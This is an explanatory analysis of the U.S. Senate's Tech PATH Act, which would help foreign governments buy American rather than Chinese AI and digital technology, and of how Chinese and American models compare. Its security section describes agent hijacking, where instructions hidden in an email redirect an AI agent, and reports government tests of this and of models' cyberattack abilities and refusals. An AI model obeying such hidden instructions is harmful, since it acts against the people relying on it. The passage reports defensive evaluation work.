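# The U.S. Tech PATH Act: a Senate bill to help foreign governments buy American AI instead of Chinese

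## What the bill proposes and why it was introduced

The U.S. Tech PATH Act is a U.S. Senate bill that would help foreign governments buy American artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips, cloud computing, telecommunications equipment and cybersecurity products. Its sponsors want those governments to have a practical alternative to buying from China. Senator Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, introduced it as S. 4570 on May 19, 2026, with Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican on the same committee.

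The U.S. Senate's *U.S. Technology Procurement and Access to Trusted Hardware Act* (2026) would have the State Department run a technology procurement program for eight years. Foreign governments would bring their needs to the program, and American officials would help them decide what to buy, find financing, deal with American export rules, train their staff and budget for later purchases. The Secretary of State could set up a new office to manage the program or assign it to an existing one. The bill would authorize $500 million for the program through fiscal year 2031.

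Reuters first reported the bill, from an advance copy. Alper (2026) wrote in *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* that the new office would "subsidize purchases by allied governments of U.S. technology" and that a $500 million fund would help pay for the program. Alper linked the bill to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's initiative for AI supply chains that depend less on China. Alper also cited the record $213 billion that China put into its Belt and Road infrastructure program in 2025. That figure indicates how much China spends abroad, but it covers infrastructure in general and doesn't measure Chinese technology sales.

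Shaheen and Ricketts later offered a full rewrite, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved a rewritten bill on June 17. The committee version keeps the design and the $500 million but changes several details, some of them important.

### The sponsors' case

Shaheen mostly emphasized delivery, saying in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen, Senator Ricketts Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* that adversaries like China understand how much a country's security now depends on adopting digital technology, and that Americans must "think seriously about how we can deliver these capabilities" to partners who want them. Shaheen said the message to the world is that "we can offer a better deal." Ricketts emphasized the technology itself: "Unlike Communist China, our technology is proven, reliable, and secure."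 According to the release, foreign governments have long been able to buy defense equipment through American programs, with guidance, financing, training and maintenance, and the sponsors want something similar for digital technology.

Section 3 of the bill gives the reasons for it more fully, in a "sense of Congress," a statement of opinion with no legal force. It says partner governments increasingly turn to competitors such as China because the products are cheap, work acceptably, are easy and quick to acquire, and come with training and maintenance. The rewrite added ease and speed to the reasons in the introduced text. The addition matters because officials who know the rules can speed up a purchase, while closing a price gap takes money.

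Section 3 then lists the dangers of buying from a competitor's companies. The competitor's government may compel them to give it access to data, networks or systems, so a buyer that depends on them loses some security and freedom of action. The buyer's systems may also stop working securely with those of the United States and its allies. Finally, buyers may adopt "digital governance practices" that conflict with American economic and security interests, which would worry Washington more than the buyer.

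The sponsors cite no figures, countries or incidents for any of this. They also say that partner governments are turning to China and that these governments "consistently signal strong demand" for trusted American technology. These claims are in slight tension, but both can be true if obstacles such as paperwork, licensing, a shortage of skills or a lack of credit keep governments from buying the American products they want. The program rests on this diagnosis. If it is right, a fairly small office could do a lot of good. But if governments buy Chinese products because they are cheap and good enough, as section 3 comes close to acknowledging, the program's success depends on the size of the subsidy, and $500 million over six fiscal years and an unknown number of countries is not much.

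The program would also leave buyers dependent on a foreign power for their networks and software, since it would aim at a "long-term arrangement with United States suppliers" and at purchases that continue after the program ends. That would be an improvement only for a buyer that trusts Washington more than Beijing, so the argument about dependence is less persuasive to a government wary of both.

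By June the sponsors were describing two aims. The committee's Republican chairman, Jim Risch, and Shaheen said jointly in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Read Out* that the bill "boosts American technological competitiveness" by helping partners buy American technology. Shaheen's summary, the committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen Secures Key Foreign Policy Wins in Committee Business Meeting*, adds "reducing reliance on Chinese technology." A purchase can serve the first aim while doing little for the second, as when a ministry signs an American cloud contract but keeps its Chinese telephone network. The committee version would require an annual report listing purchases, their value and the companies that made the sales, but the report would have no specific entry for Chinese equipment replaced or kept out. In a separate yearly review, the Secretary of State would use Chinese market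 share to decide which technologies the program should cover.

### The terms

American officials speak of the "AI stack," meaning the layers that an AI service needs in order to run. President Trump's Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gives an official list:

- chips and servers, with data center storage, cloud services and networking
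- the systems that collect and label data
- AI models
- security measures
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or agriculture

A resolution that Shaheen cosponsored, announced by Senator Coons's office (2025), uses a shorter definition of the stack that includes only chips, cloud infrastructure and models. According to *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the order caused a great deal of confusion inside and outside government about what "stack" covers.

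The bill largely avoids this problem because it lists many products that are only loosely connected with AI, such as subsea cables, firewalls, industrial control software and gene sequencers. It does not require a government to take the whole stack, so a health ministry could buy only cybersecurity tools.

The list includes both closed and open-weight AI models. Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and run it on their own machines. A government using an open-weight model can keep sensitive data on its own premises, and no supplier can switch off its copy, but it has to find the computers and people to run it.

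The program would have to comply with U.S. export controls, the laws that forbid certain goods, software and know-how from going abroad or require a license first. Both sponsors want tighter controls on China. Weeks before introducing their own bill, they cosponsored Senator Jim Banks's proposal to keep advanced AI chips from the Chinese military and surveillance apparatus, described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). A December release from Senator Ricketts's office (2025), about another chip-control bill that Shaheen cosponsored, pairs that aim with the need to "win the race to deploy our full AI tech stack around the world." The Tech PATH Act is therefore part of a policy that promotes American AI abroad while restricting China's access to it. These aims can conflict, since each extra check on where a chip ends up can delay a sale that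 the program is supposed to speed up.

S. 4570 is an authorization, which permits Congress to provide money for a purpose but does not itself provide it. The State Department's budget comes through separate appropriations bills, such as H.R. 8595 for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Record (2026) for July shows that the House passed H.R. 8595.

The Senate first refers a bill to a committee, which may amend it and then "report" it, or send it to the full Senate. The Senate and House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto. A bill that has not completed this process when the two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors have to start again. The committee approved S. 4570 by voice vote in a batch of 22 bills, according to the transcript in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2026). Risch reported it on July 27.

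### The agencies

The program would be run by the State Department's Bureau for Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which leads American foreign policy on cyberspace and digital technology, according to an April 2025 description by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Congress also told the bureau to promote secure internet infrastructure and build up partners' cyber defenses, according to a commentary in CyberScoop. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, reported that a reorganization in 2025 split the bureau into three and cut its staff. The post of ambassador, who heads the bureau, was vacant from the start of the current Trump administration until the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady on August 7, 2026.

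The bill would give a commercial task to a shrunken diplomatic bureau. The committee version requires the office to include people with experience in selling, deploying or buying digital technology, while the introduced text asked only for expertise in grants and evaluation. But the committee version also drops a provision that would have let the Secretary of State hire up to ten people outside the normal civil-service rules. New offices use provisions like this to find such people quickly.

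The Commerce Department both promotes and controls American exports. It has officers abroad who help American companies find customers, and its Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Entity List of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions. Under the bill, Commerce would work with the State Department to decide which technology counts as trusted.

Three smaller agencies help finance and plan sales and projects abroad. The Development Finance Corporation invests in projects, mostly in developing countries, and insures them against political risk. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees other lenders' loans to them. The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and technical assistance, usually before anyone has signed a contract.

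The introduced text listed all three among the agencies the State Department should coordinate with. The committee version leaves out the Export-Import Bank, which is odd for a bill about helping foreigners pay for American products. The omission may make little practical difference, because the list is only illustrative and the department could still work with the bank. The administration's AI Action Plan, as quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, also includes the bank among the agencies meant to help with AI exports.

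### Who could buy, and where the money would go

The bill is meant to help a "foreign government partner" buy American AI. It defines that term only by specifying that it includes international organizations. A partner does not need a treaty of alliance with the United States, although early press accounts referred to "allied governments" (Alper) and "U.S. allies" (the trade publication MeriTalk). The bill excludes countries of concern (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), countries under Treasury sanctions, and governments that the Secretary of State finds to be using such technology for repression.

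The wider term suits the bill's purpose. The State Department would have to choose which governments to approach first by assessing the risks of their adopting technology from countries of concern. A country that has a Chinese offer and no alliance with the United States could rank near the top, and a program limited to allies would exclude it.

The bill also allows non-American sellers. Technology qualifies as trusted if no country of concern owns, controls or influences its supplier and the product poses no unacceptable security risk. The bill provides for guidelines on the entry of "trusted foreign" suppliers, and its sponsors refer to "American and allied" technology in their release.

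The bill would authorize $500 million for the State Department's existing Cyberspace, Digital Connectivity, and Related Technologies (CDT) Fund. If Congress passed the bill but appropriated nothing, the program would exist in law with no new money to spend. Alper also simplified this part of the bill, writing that it would create a $500 million fund.

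## What Chinese suppliers offer foreign governments

The sponsors of the Tech PATH Act think governments buy Chinese technology because it is cheap, works well enough and is easy to get. The evidence mostly supports them, though the appeal varies by layer of the AI stack. Chinese companies sell networks, cameras and data centers, often with a loan, but have had few advanced AI chips to spare for export. Their AI models are free to download, which will make them the hardest Chinese product for a purchase subsidy to compete with.

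### What the $213 billion counts

The Belt and Road figure in early coverage of the bill comes from *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2025*, by Christoph Nedopil of Griffith University in Australia (Nedopil, 2026). Nedopil counted about 350 deals worth $213.5 billion in the 150 countries that have signed a cooperation agreement with China. He counts a deal once the parties have signed a contract or an investor has clearly announced it, and tries to include projects of about $20 million or more.

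Alper wrote that China "poured" this money into the program, which overstates China's outlay. Construction contracts make up $128.4 billion of the total, or 60 percent. Under these contracts, a Chinese company builds something for a customer in the host country, and the customer must pay for it. The customer often borrows the money from Chinese banks or the contractor, sometimes secured by a guarantee from the host government or by future oil and gas sales. Chinese investment accounts for the other $85.2 billion. Both figures cover commitments made in 2025, and some projects may never go ahead.

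Most of the deals do not involve digital technology. Energy accounts for 43 percent, including a $20 billion gas project in Nigeria. Nedopil puts "technology and manufacturing" at $28.7 billion, or 13 percent of the total, although the same report elsewhere gives the technology sector's share as 9 percent. The $28.7 billion includes data centers and semiconductors, but also a $2.1 billion battery factory in Portugal and a $700 million solar glass plant in Egypt. China's deals in the products the bill covers must therefore total less than $28.7 billion, perhaps much less.

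Nedopil's count also excludes a TikTok data center in Brazil worth more than $37 billion, because Brazil has not joined the Belt and Road. That is more than the whole technology and manufacturing category. The count misses many software contracts, because they are worth less than $20 million, and free models, because they have no price. The $213 billion and the bill's $500 million measure such different things that comparing them is close to meaningless.

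### Networks, cameras and data centers

Chinese suppliers have their longest record in physical systems, such as surveillance equipment. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries. Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, supplied at least 50 of them, while American companies supplied 32. The study used press reports, company documents and other public material, and recorded whether a country had the technology but not how much. The count is also seven years old, so it is better evidence of how widely Chinese companies had spread than of their market share today.

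Feldstein found that Chinese companies' technology often came with soft loans, which have easier terms than a commercial bank would give, and named Kenya and Uganda among the countries where these loans mattered. Uganda's police confirmed to Reuters in 2019 that they had bought a $126 million Huawei camera network, which the government wanted after a run of unsolved killings. A police force in that position has an urgent problem, has little cash, and wants one supplier to install a whole working system.

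Senegal had a different stated aim, digital sovereignty, or control over the country's own data. In June 2021 President Macky Sall opened a national data center outside Dakar, built with Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan, and ordered the government to move its data there from servers abroad. Senegal wanted a data center on its own soil, which a subscription to an American cloud service with servers in another country would not have provided. To win the contract, an American seller would have needed to offer a local data center and a lender to finance it.

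These cases fit the bill's diagnosis fairly well. Credit, training and a complete package all mattered, and the program would try to supply them. Competing would also be expensive. At Uganda's price, $500 million would cover the full cost of four camera networks, so the program would have to use its money mainly to draw in other lenders.

### Few chips to spare

In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors by the end of 2026. A day later Teo's office withdrew the remarks without explanation, and the trade ministry described the project as a private company's venture. The week before the announcement, the U.S. Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. Malaysia buys large numbers of American chips for its data centers, so it had a lot to lose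 from a dispute with Washington.

Huawei probably couldn't have served many such customers anyway. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Chinese factories may have expanded since, but Chinese developers evidently still want more chips than they can buy at home. In November 2026, the House Select Committee on China alleged that China uses "sophisticated smuggling networks" to get advanced semiconductor technology (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud*, 2026). Smuggling is only an indirect sign of a shortage, since buyers may also smuggle foreign chips because they are better than the domestic ones available.

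Foreign governments that don't buy American chips have often had to wait or go without. A subsidy for chips may therefore pay for sales that American companies would have made anyway.

### Models that cost nothing to download

The position is reversed for open-weight models. The leading Chinese models are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the GLM series from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, describes Chinese labs as "now the global default for open-weight AI."

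Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, but they started from a low base. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and American developers had 15.8 percent. These figures don't show how many governments use the models, because software often downloads the same model repeatedly, and a ministry that downloads one copy and runs it for years counts once.

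Singapore is a well-documented case of public-sector adoption. AI Singapore, a state-funded national program, builds models for Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. It based earlier versions on two American open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, which handled the region's languages well and had been trained on 119 languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Malay. A compressed version of the new model could run on a good laptop. Singapore is rich, has plenty of skilled staff and works closely with the American military, so none of the obstacles that the program would remove kept it from using an American model.

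American companies have made the same kind of choice. *Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, examines Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It draws on company documents, internal evaluations and written answers collected over seven months. Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The committees concluded that cost, freedom to customize and near-frontier performance drive adoption of Chinese models, and that no American open-weight model matches them at the price and quality customers want. A ministry that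 answers citizens' questions has much the same task as Airbnb's support desk, though three American companies can't represent foreign ministries.

Estimates of the price advantage vary widely. A study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on marketplaces such as OpenRouter, according to the Chinese translation published as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the running cost of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, at roughly half that of leading American models. The U.S. government tested DeepSeek in 2025 and found it more expensive than American models. These results need not conflict, because sellers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and a model with a low price per token can still cost more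 per completed task if it uses more tokens or fails more often.

Chinese developers can charge so little partly because investors and the state help cover their losses. The House committees list state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing among the developers' sources of support. China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence," and researchers at a Chinese state academy have written of combining "low-cost technology exports" with lasting dependence. Z.ai's investors seem to expect their returns later, since the stock market valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026 even though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

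The terms for using Chinese models are already tightening. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, but it might have to pay for the next version or do without it. American officials could fairly raise this risk with a government planning ten years ahead, though it would matter less to one that needs a working system by next spring.

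### How far Chinese models trail

The fullest public comparisons of Chinese and American models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI gives many models the same tasks and combines the results into one scale using item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. It can then identify which earlier American model a Chinese model matches. In April 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

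An average of this kind hides large differences between tasks. These are some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models that were available when it was released:

| Task (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for high schools (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
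| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Building attacks on a web browser's software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The models do almost equally well on mathematics and science questions, but they differ on long practical tasks. The gap is especially wide on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, so developers can't have trained their models on the answers. GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, although Z.ai had placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding.

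A ministry that wants to translate documents or answer routine questions would hardly notice the gap between Chinese and American models, but one that wants AI agents to rewrite old tax software would notice it, because American products are better at that work.

The lag is also shrinking, at least in cybersecurity. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same round. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76 percent for the top American models. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached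 step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and said the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST identified the Z.ai model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. The House committees concluded in November that nobody could still assume a safe six-month American lead in such fields. Five months is close to six, but a program that would run for eight years can't rely on a lead of only a few months.

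### Security and censorship

Section 3 of the bill warns that a supplier's government may compel it to hand over a customer's data. This is a reasonable worry about a Chinese-run network or cloud service, or about DeepSeek's own app, because users send it their questions. It applies much less to a model that a ministry downloads and runs on its own cloud servers. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, using weights from Hugging Face, so its test data never went to Z.ai.

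The ministry would still have to trust the model's behavior. One danger is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2 in a simulated workplace with email, a calendar and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to invent new attacks suited to each model it tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. In 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones. The improvement suggests that the weakness came from how particular companies trained their models, and that Chinese developers can fix it.

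Censorship is a more persistent problem. In the 2025 tests of three DeepSeek and four American models, the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. CAISI later found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking "highly censored in Chinese," at rates similar to the most censored DeepSeek model's. This could be a serious defect for a foreign ministry or a school system, but it would matter less in software that reads invoices. The evidence is getting old, though, because CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has no censorship test and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covers only cyber abilities.

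CAISI also tested whether the models refuse dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions but never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway. These results are alarming, but they have little bearing on whether a government should buy the model. The House committees cite a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Those banks would have been no safer if South Korea's ministries had used only American AI, because the attacker could still have downloaded the model.

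The committees also fear that Chinese models may have hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss. A model could pass CAISI's tests and still have such flaws. This risk is a reason for caution in defense or power grids, where a rare failure could be disastrous, but a weaker reason to ban Qwen from a tourist office.

CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the department that promotes American exports. Announcing the 2025 results, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." But CAISI publishes its methods, and it reported GLM-5.2's strengths as well as its weaknesses, which makes its criticism more credible. The bigger problem is that results can come out too late to help a foreign official who is choosing a model now. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security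 that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings then stayed inside the government.

Chinese commentators mostly question American motives. The editors who introduced the CNAS translation on Huxiu told readers to treat it critically, as American speculation rather than objective fact. They argued that the United States uses the world's reliance on its software, payment systems and satellites as a weapon, and cited the restrictions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. They also argued that Chinese models threaten this American monopoly. These arguments don't rebut any of the test scores, but they may persuade governments that fear American sanctions more than Chinese censorship.

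### Subsidizing against a free product

A purchase subsidy can at most cut the price of an American model to zero, and Qwen's weights are already free. Even then, Qwen would keep an advantage, because an engineer can download it in an afternoon without applying to anyone. A government using the American program would have to describe its needs, wait for advice and satisfy the program's conditions. The bill's sponsors say ease and speed are among the reasons governments choose Chinese products.

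To run GLM-5.2, CAISI needed cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A ministry that wants a large model to answer thousands of people at once needs similar servers, along with engineers, security and technical support. It has to pay for all of this whichever model it picks, and American companies are strong in most of it, so the program would do best to spend its money on these services and equipment.

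The program could succeed in selling American computing and still serve only one of the sponsors' two aims. Airbnb runs the Chinese model Qwen on the servers of a provider based in the United States, and a foreign ministry could likewise pay an American company for cloud computing while relying on a Chinese model. To serve both aims, the program would have to offer the computing together with an American model good enough that the ministry would not want to replace it. For a government that insists on keeping its data at home, that model would have to be open-weight.

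Washington could also use pressure. In August, the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition and stay out of Beijing's framework, according to a Reuters report that Semafor summarized. Malaysia's retreat in 2025 suggests that such pressure can work on purchases of chips, which are physical goods that need a supplier. Model downloads are harder to police because, as the House committees point out, users can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

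### The bill on American open models

A House bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), addresses the problem from the supply side. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it on August 27, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*. It would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models, partly by identifying barriers to their adoption and coordinating with American companies, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The department would also publicize the risks of models from foreign adversaries.

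The idea has support in the administration and the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that more open-source AI was key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). An August letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership would be measured more by a strong open ecosystem than by any one frontier model. But American companies have a commercial reason to hesitate. A developer that gives away its best model loses the fees it could charge for access, and it has no equivalent of China's state funds to cover the loss.

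*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, dismissed the bill as a sign of "deep-seated anxiety in Washington." The title still makes a fair point. Developers adopt an open model because it is good and convenient, and the Commerce Department can't make a model good or convenient by coordinating. Publishing the risks of Chinese models would be more useful if the warnings were specific and prompt, which American testing often hasn't been.

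H.R. 10152 and the Tech PATH Act would work better together. If American companies released open-weight models that matched Qwen in Thai or Swahili, the State Department could help foreign ministries pay for the servers and train the staff to run them. Without such models, the department would be subsidizing closed services for governments that may want models they can keep. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved Evans's bill, H.R. 10152, on September 1 and sent it to the full committee. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

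## How a purchase under the bill would work

Under the Tech PATH Act, foreign governments would choose and buy their own technology, and the State Department would help with almost every other part of the process, including some of the cost. The bill's main provisions are lists of purposes and duties rather than a procedure, but most of them fall into an obvious order, since officials have to find a buyer before they can study its needs or pay for anything. The department would have wide discretion at each step. The Senate committee's version contains no formula for choosing among governments, no subsidy rate and no deadline for answering a buyer.

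### Finding buyers

A purchase would probably begin at an American embassy. The bill directs the Secretary of State to identify interested governments through the Commerce Department's commercial officers abroad and through regional technology officers, who are diplomats handling technology policy.

Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the goals of the technology officers' program include shaping diplomatic agreements on technology and working with research labs and venture capitalists. Congress did not create the program to sell products. It also has few officers. A 2022 law required a plan to expand it to at least 15, or about one for every dozen countries. The Code authorizes up to $25 million a year for the program through fiscal year 2027, and section 7 of the bill would extend that to 2032.

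Section 6 would require the Secretary to try to place at least one full-time employee with technology expertise at the American mission in every participating country. This would apply only after a country joins, so a commercial officer or a technology officer visiting from elsewhere would often handle the first conversation. The committee version also adds a study of whether Foreign Service officers should have a separate technology career track. The study would take up to a year, and a new track would need several more years to produce experienced officers.

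The department would give priority to governments at risk of adopting Chinese technology, so governments would have a reason to seek Chinese offers. A ministry with a quote from Huawei would seem a more urgent case than one that has always bought American technology, and the bill doesn't require anyone to check how serious the Chinese offer is.

### What a government could ask for

The program is supposed to be "demand-driven," meaning it would respond to needs the partner government has identified. A health ministry could bring a problem, such as hospitals that can't share records, and would not have to pick from an American catalog. In its annual report, the department would have to explain how each purchase meets the buyer's original request, which would make it a little harder for officials to steer a ministry toward something else.

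The head of the new office would set strategic priorities every year in line with American national security, and no government would be entitled to assistance. For example, the office could reject a ministry's request for accounting software in a year when the priority was subsea cables.

The bill tells the Secretary to give priority to five groups of technology:

- Software, including operating systems, business management programs, cloud storage and computing, and the systems that control factories and power plants
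- Hardware, including processors, networking equipment, operators' control panels and gene sequencers
- Cybersecurity products, such as firewalls and tools that detect intruders, to which the committee version adds training and consulting
- Telecommunications equipment, including subsea cables, cellular equipment and satellite infrastructure, to which the committee version adds broadband networks
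- Products that help a government adopt AI, including computing power, storage, memory, models, model licenses and applications

The AI group also covers "edge" AI, which runs on a device near the user instead of in a distant data center. The bill gives next-generation smartphones and their operating systems as examples, so a government's purchase of new phones for its nurses might count as buying AI.

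The bill never defines artificial intelligence. It defines the AI group by purpose, as equipment and products "to enable the adoption" of AI, so the same server could count as AI if it ran a chatbot and as hardware if it ran payroll. The classification makes little difference, because the program could give every group the same help. The omissions matter more. The bill's list leaves out systems for collecting and labeling data, which the administration's official list of the AI stack includes, and the electrical and cooling equipment that a data center needs. A country with an unreliable power grid could get help buying American processors and still be unable to run them.

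The Secretary's yearly review of the list depends on the market share of countries of concern, so it would be hard to add a technology that China sells little of, even if partner governments badly need it.

### American technology or allied technology

According to its formal title, the bill is meant to help partner governments buy "United States-origin" technology. Its provisions don't define that phrase. They rely on the definition of trusted technology, which doesn't depend on where a product comes from.

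The guidelines for "trusted foreign" suppliers would let allied companies take part, but the program would also have to build long-term procurement "pipelines" with American providers. The spending rules restrict which governments and agencies can receive the money but don't require the product to be American. On the most natural reading, the program could help a government buy from an allied company, though the program's officials would have good reason to prefer an American one.

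The flexibility is useful for telecommunications. No American company makes complete mobile networks on the scale of Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland, so a program that excluded those two would have little to offer a country considering Huawei. A strict rule of origin would cause trouble even for American brands such as Nvidia, which designs its AI chips in the United States but relies heavily on factories in Taiwan.

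AI models are harder to classify because American companies now build products on Chinese open-weight models. Suppose an American company adapts Alibaba's Qwen to read medical records and sells the result to a foreign ministry. No country of concern controls the supplier, but the definition also covers a product's "manufacturer," which might or might not include the company that trained the original model. If it doesn't, the Secretary would have to either exclude the product as an unacceptable security risk or let the program help pay for it.

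The bill also doesn't establish whether officials deciding what to trust would approve companies, products or individual versions of a product. This hardly matters for subsea cables, but AI developers release new models every few months. If each version needed its own approval, ministries would often be choosing among outdated models.

### Studies and approval

After a government made a request, the department would assess that government's needs and its ability to put help to use, which the bill calls by the foreign-aid term "absorptive capacity." A feasibility study would identify which system could solve the problem and how to install it. A sustainability assessment would then determine whether the government could afford to keep it running.

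These studies could save a buyer from an expensive mistake, such as a data center that nobody in the country knows how to run. They could also delay a purchase. The deadlines in section 4 apply only to reviews, reports and notices to Congress, so a ministry could wait a year for its feasibility study without anyone breaking the law.

The committee version adds "United States industry technical experts" to the introduced text. They would help buyers understand their options and advise on which technologies to prioritize. Their help would be valuable, since few diplomats can judge a cloud contract or estimate how many chips a model requires. But many people with this knowledge work for companies that want the sale. An engineer from a cloud company could help a ministry write requirements that suit that company's products. The bill has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own for these experts,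 so the department would have to write one or rely on general federal ethics law.

The committee also loosened the bill's language on cybersecurity. The introduced text required purchases to be consistent with American cybersecurity standards. The committee version refers to standards "appropriate to relevant policy goals of the United States," which gives officials more room to decide which standards apply. It also removes the Department of Homeland Security from the list of agencies the State Department should coordinate with. The State Department could still ask Homeland Security whether a product is safe, and would have good reason to, because Homeland Security contains the agency that helps defend the federal government's civilian networks.

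After a security assessment, the office's director would "select and approve all partnerships" in coordination with other officials. The director would approve partnerships rather than individual sales, so one approval could perhaps cover several purchases over several years. The bill sets no scoring system and no minimum or maximum income for participating countries. A fixed formula would work badly for countries with such different needs, since Singapore would need almost none of the help that Senegal would. But without published criteria, a rejected government can't tell what to improve, and companies have more to gain by lobbying for the customers they favor.

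### The office and its staff

Giving the program to an existing office in the cyber bureau would be quicker than creating the new Office of United States Technology Procurement. One candidate is the Office of Strategy, Programs and Communications, which manages the bureau's digital foreign aid. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) reported that layoffs in July 2025 affected two of that office's Foreign Service officers, including the deputy director. The office that handles relations with individual countries lost about five people, or half its team. A former official told Nextgov/FCW that the bureau was also due to absorb AI specialists and quantum computing scientists from two other offices, but that the department largely eliminated those offices first.

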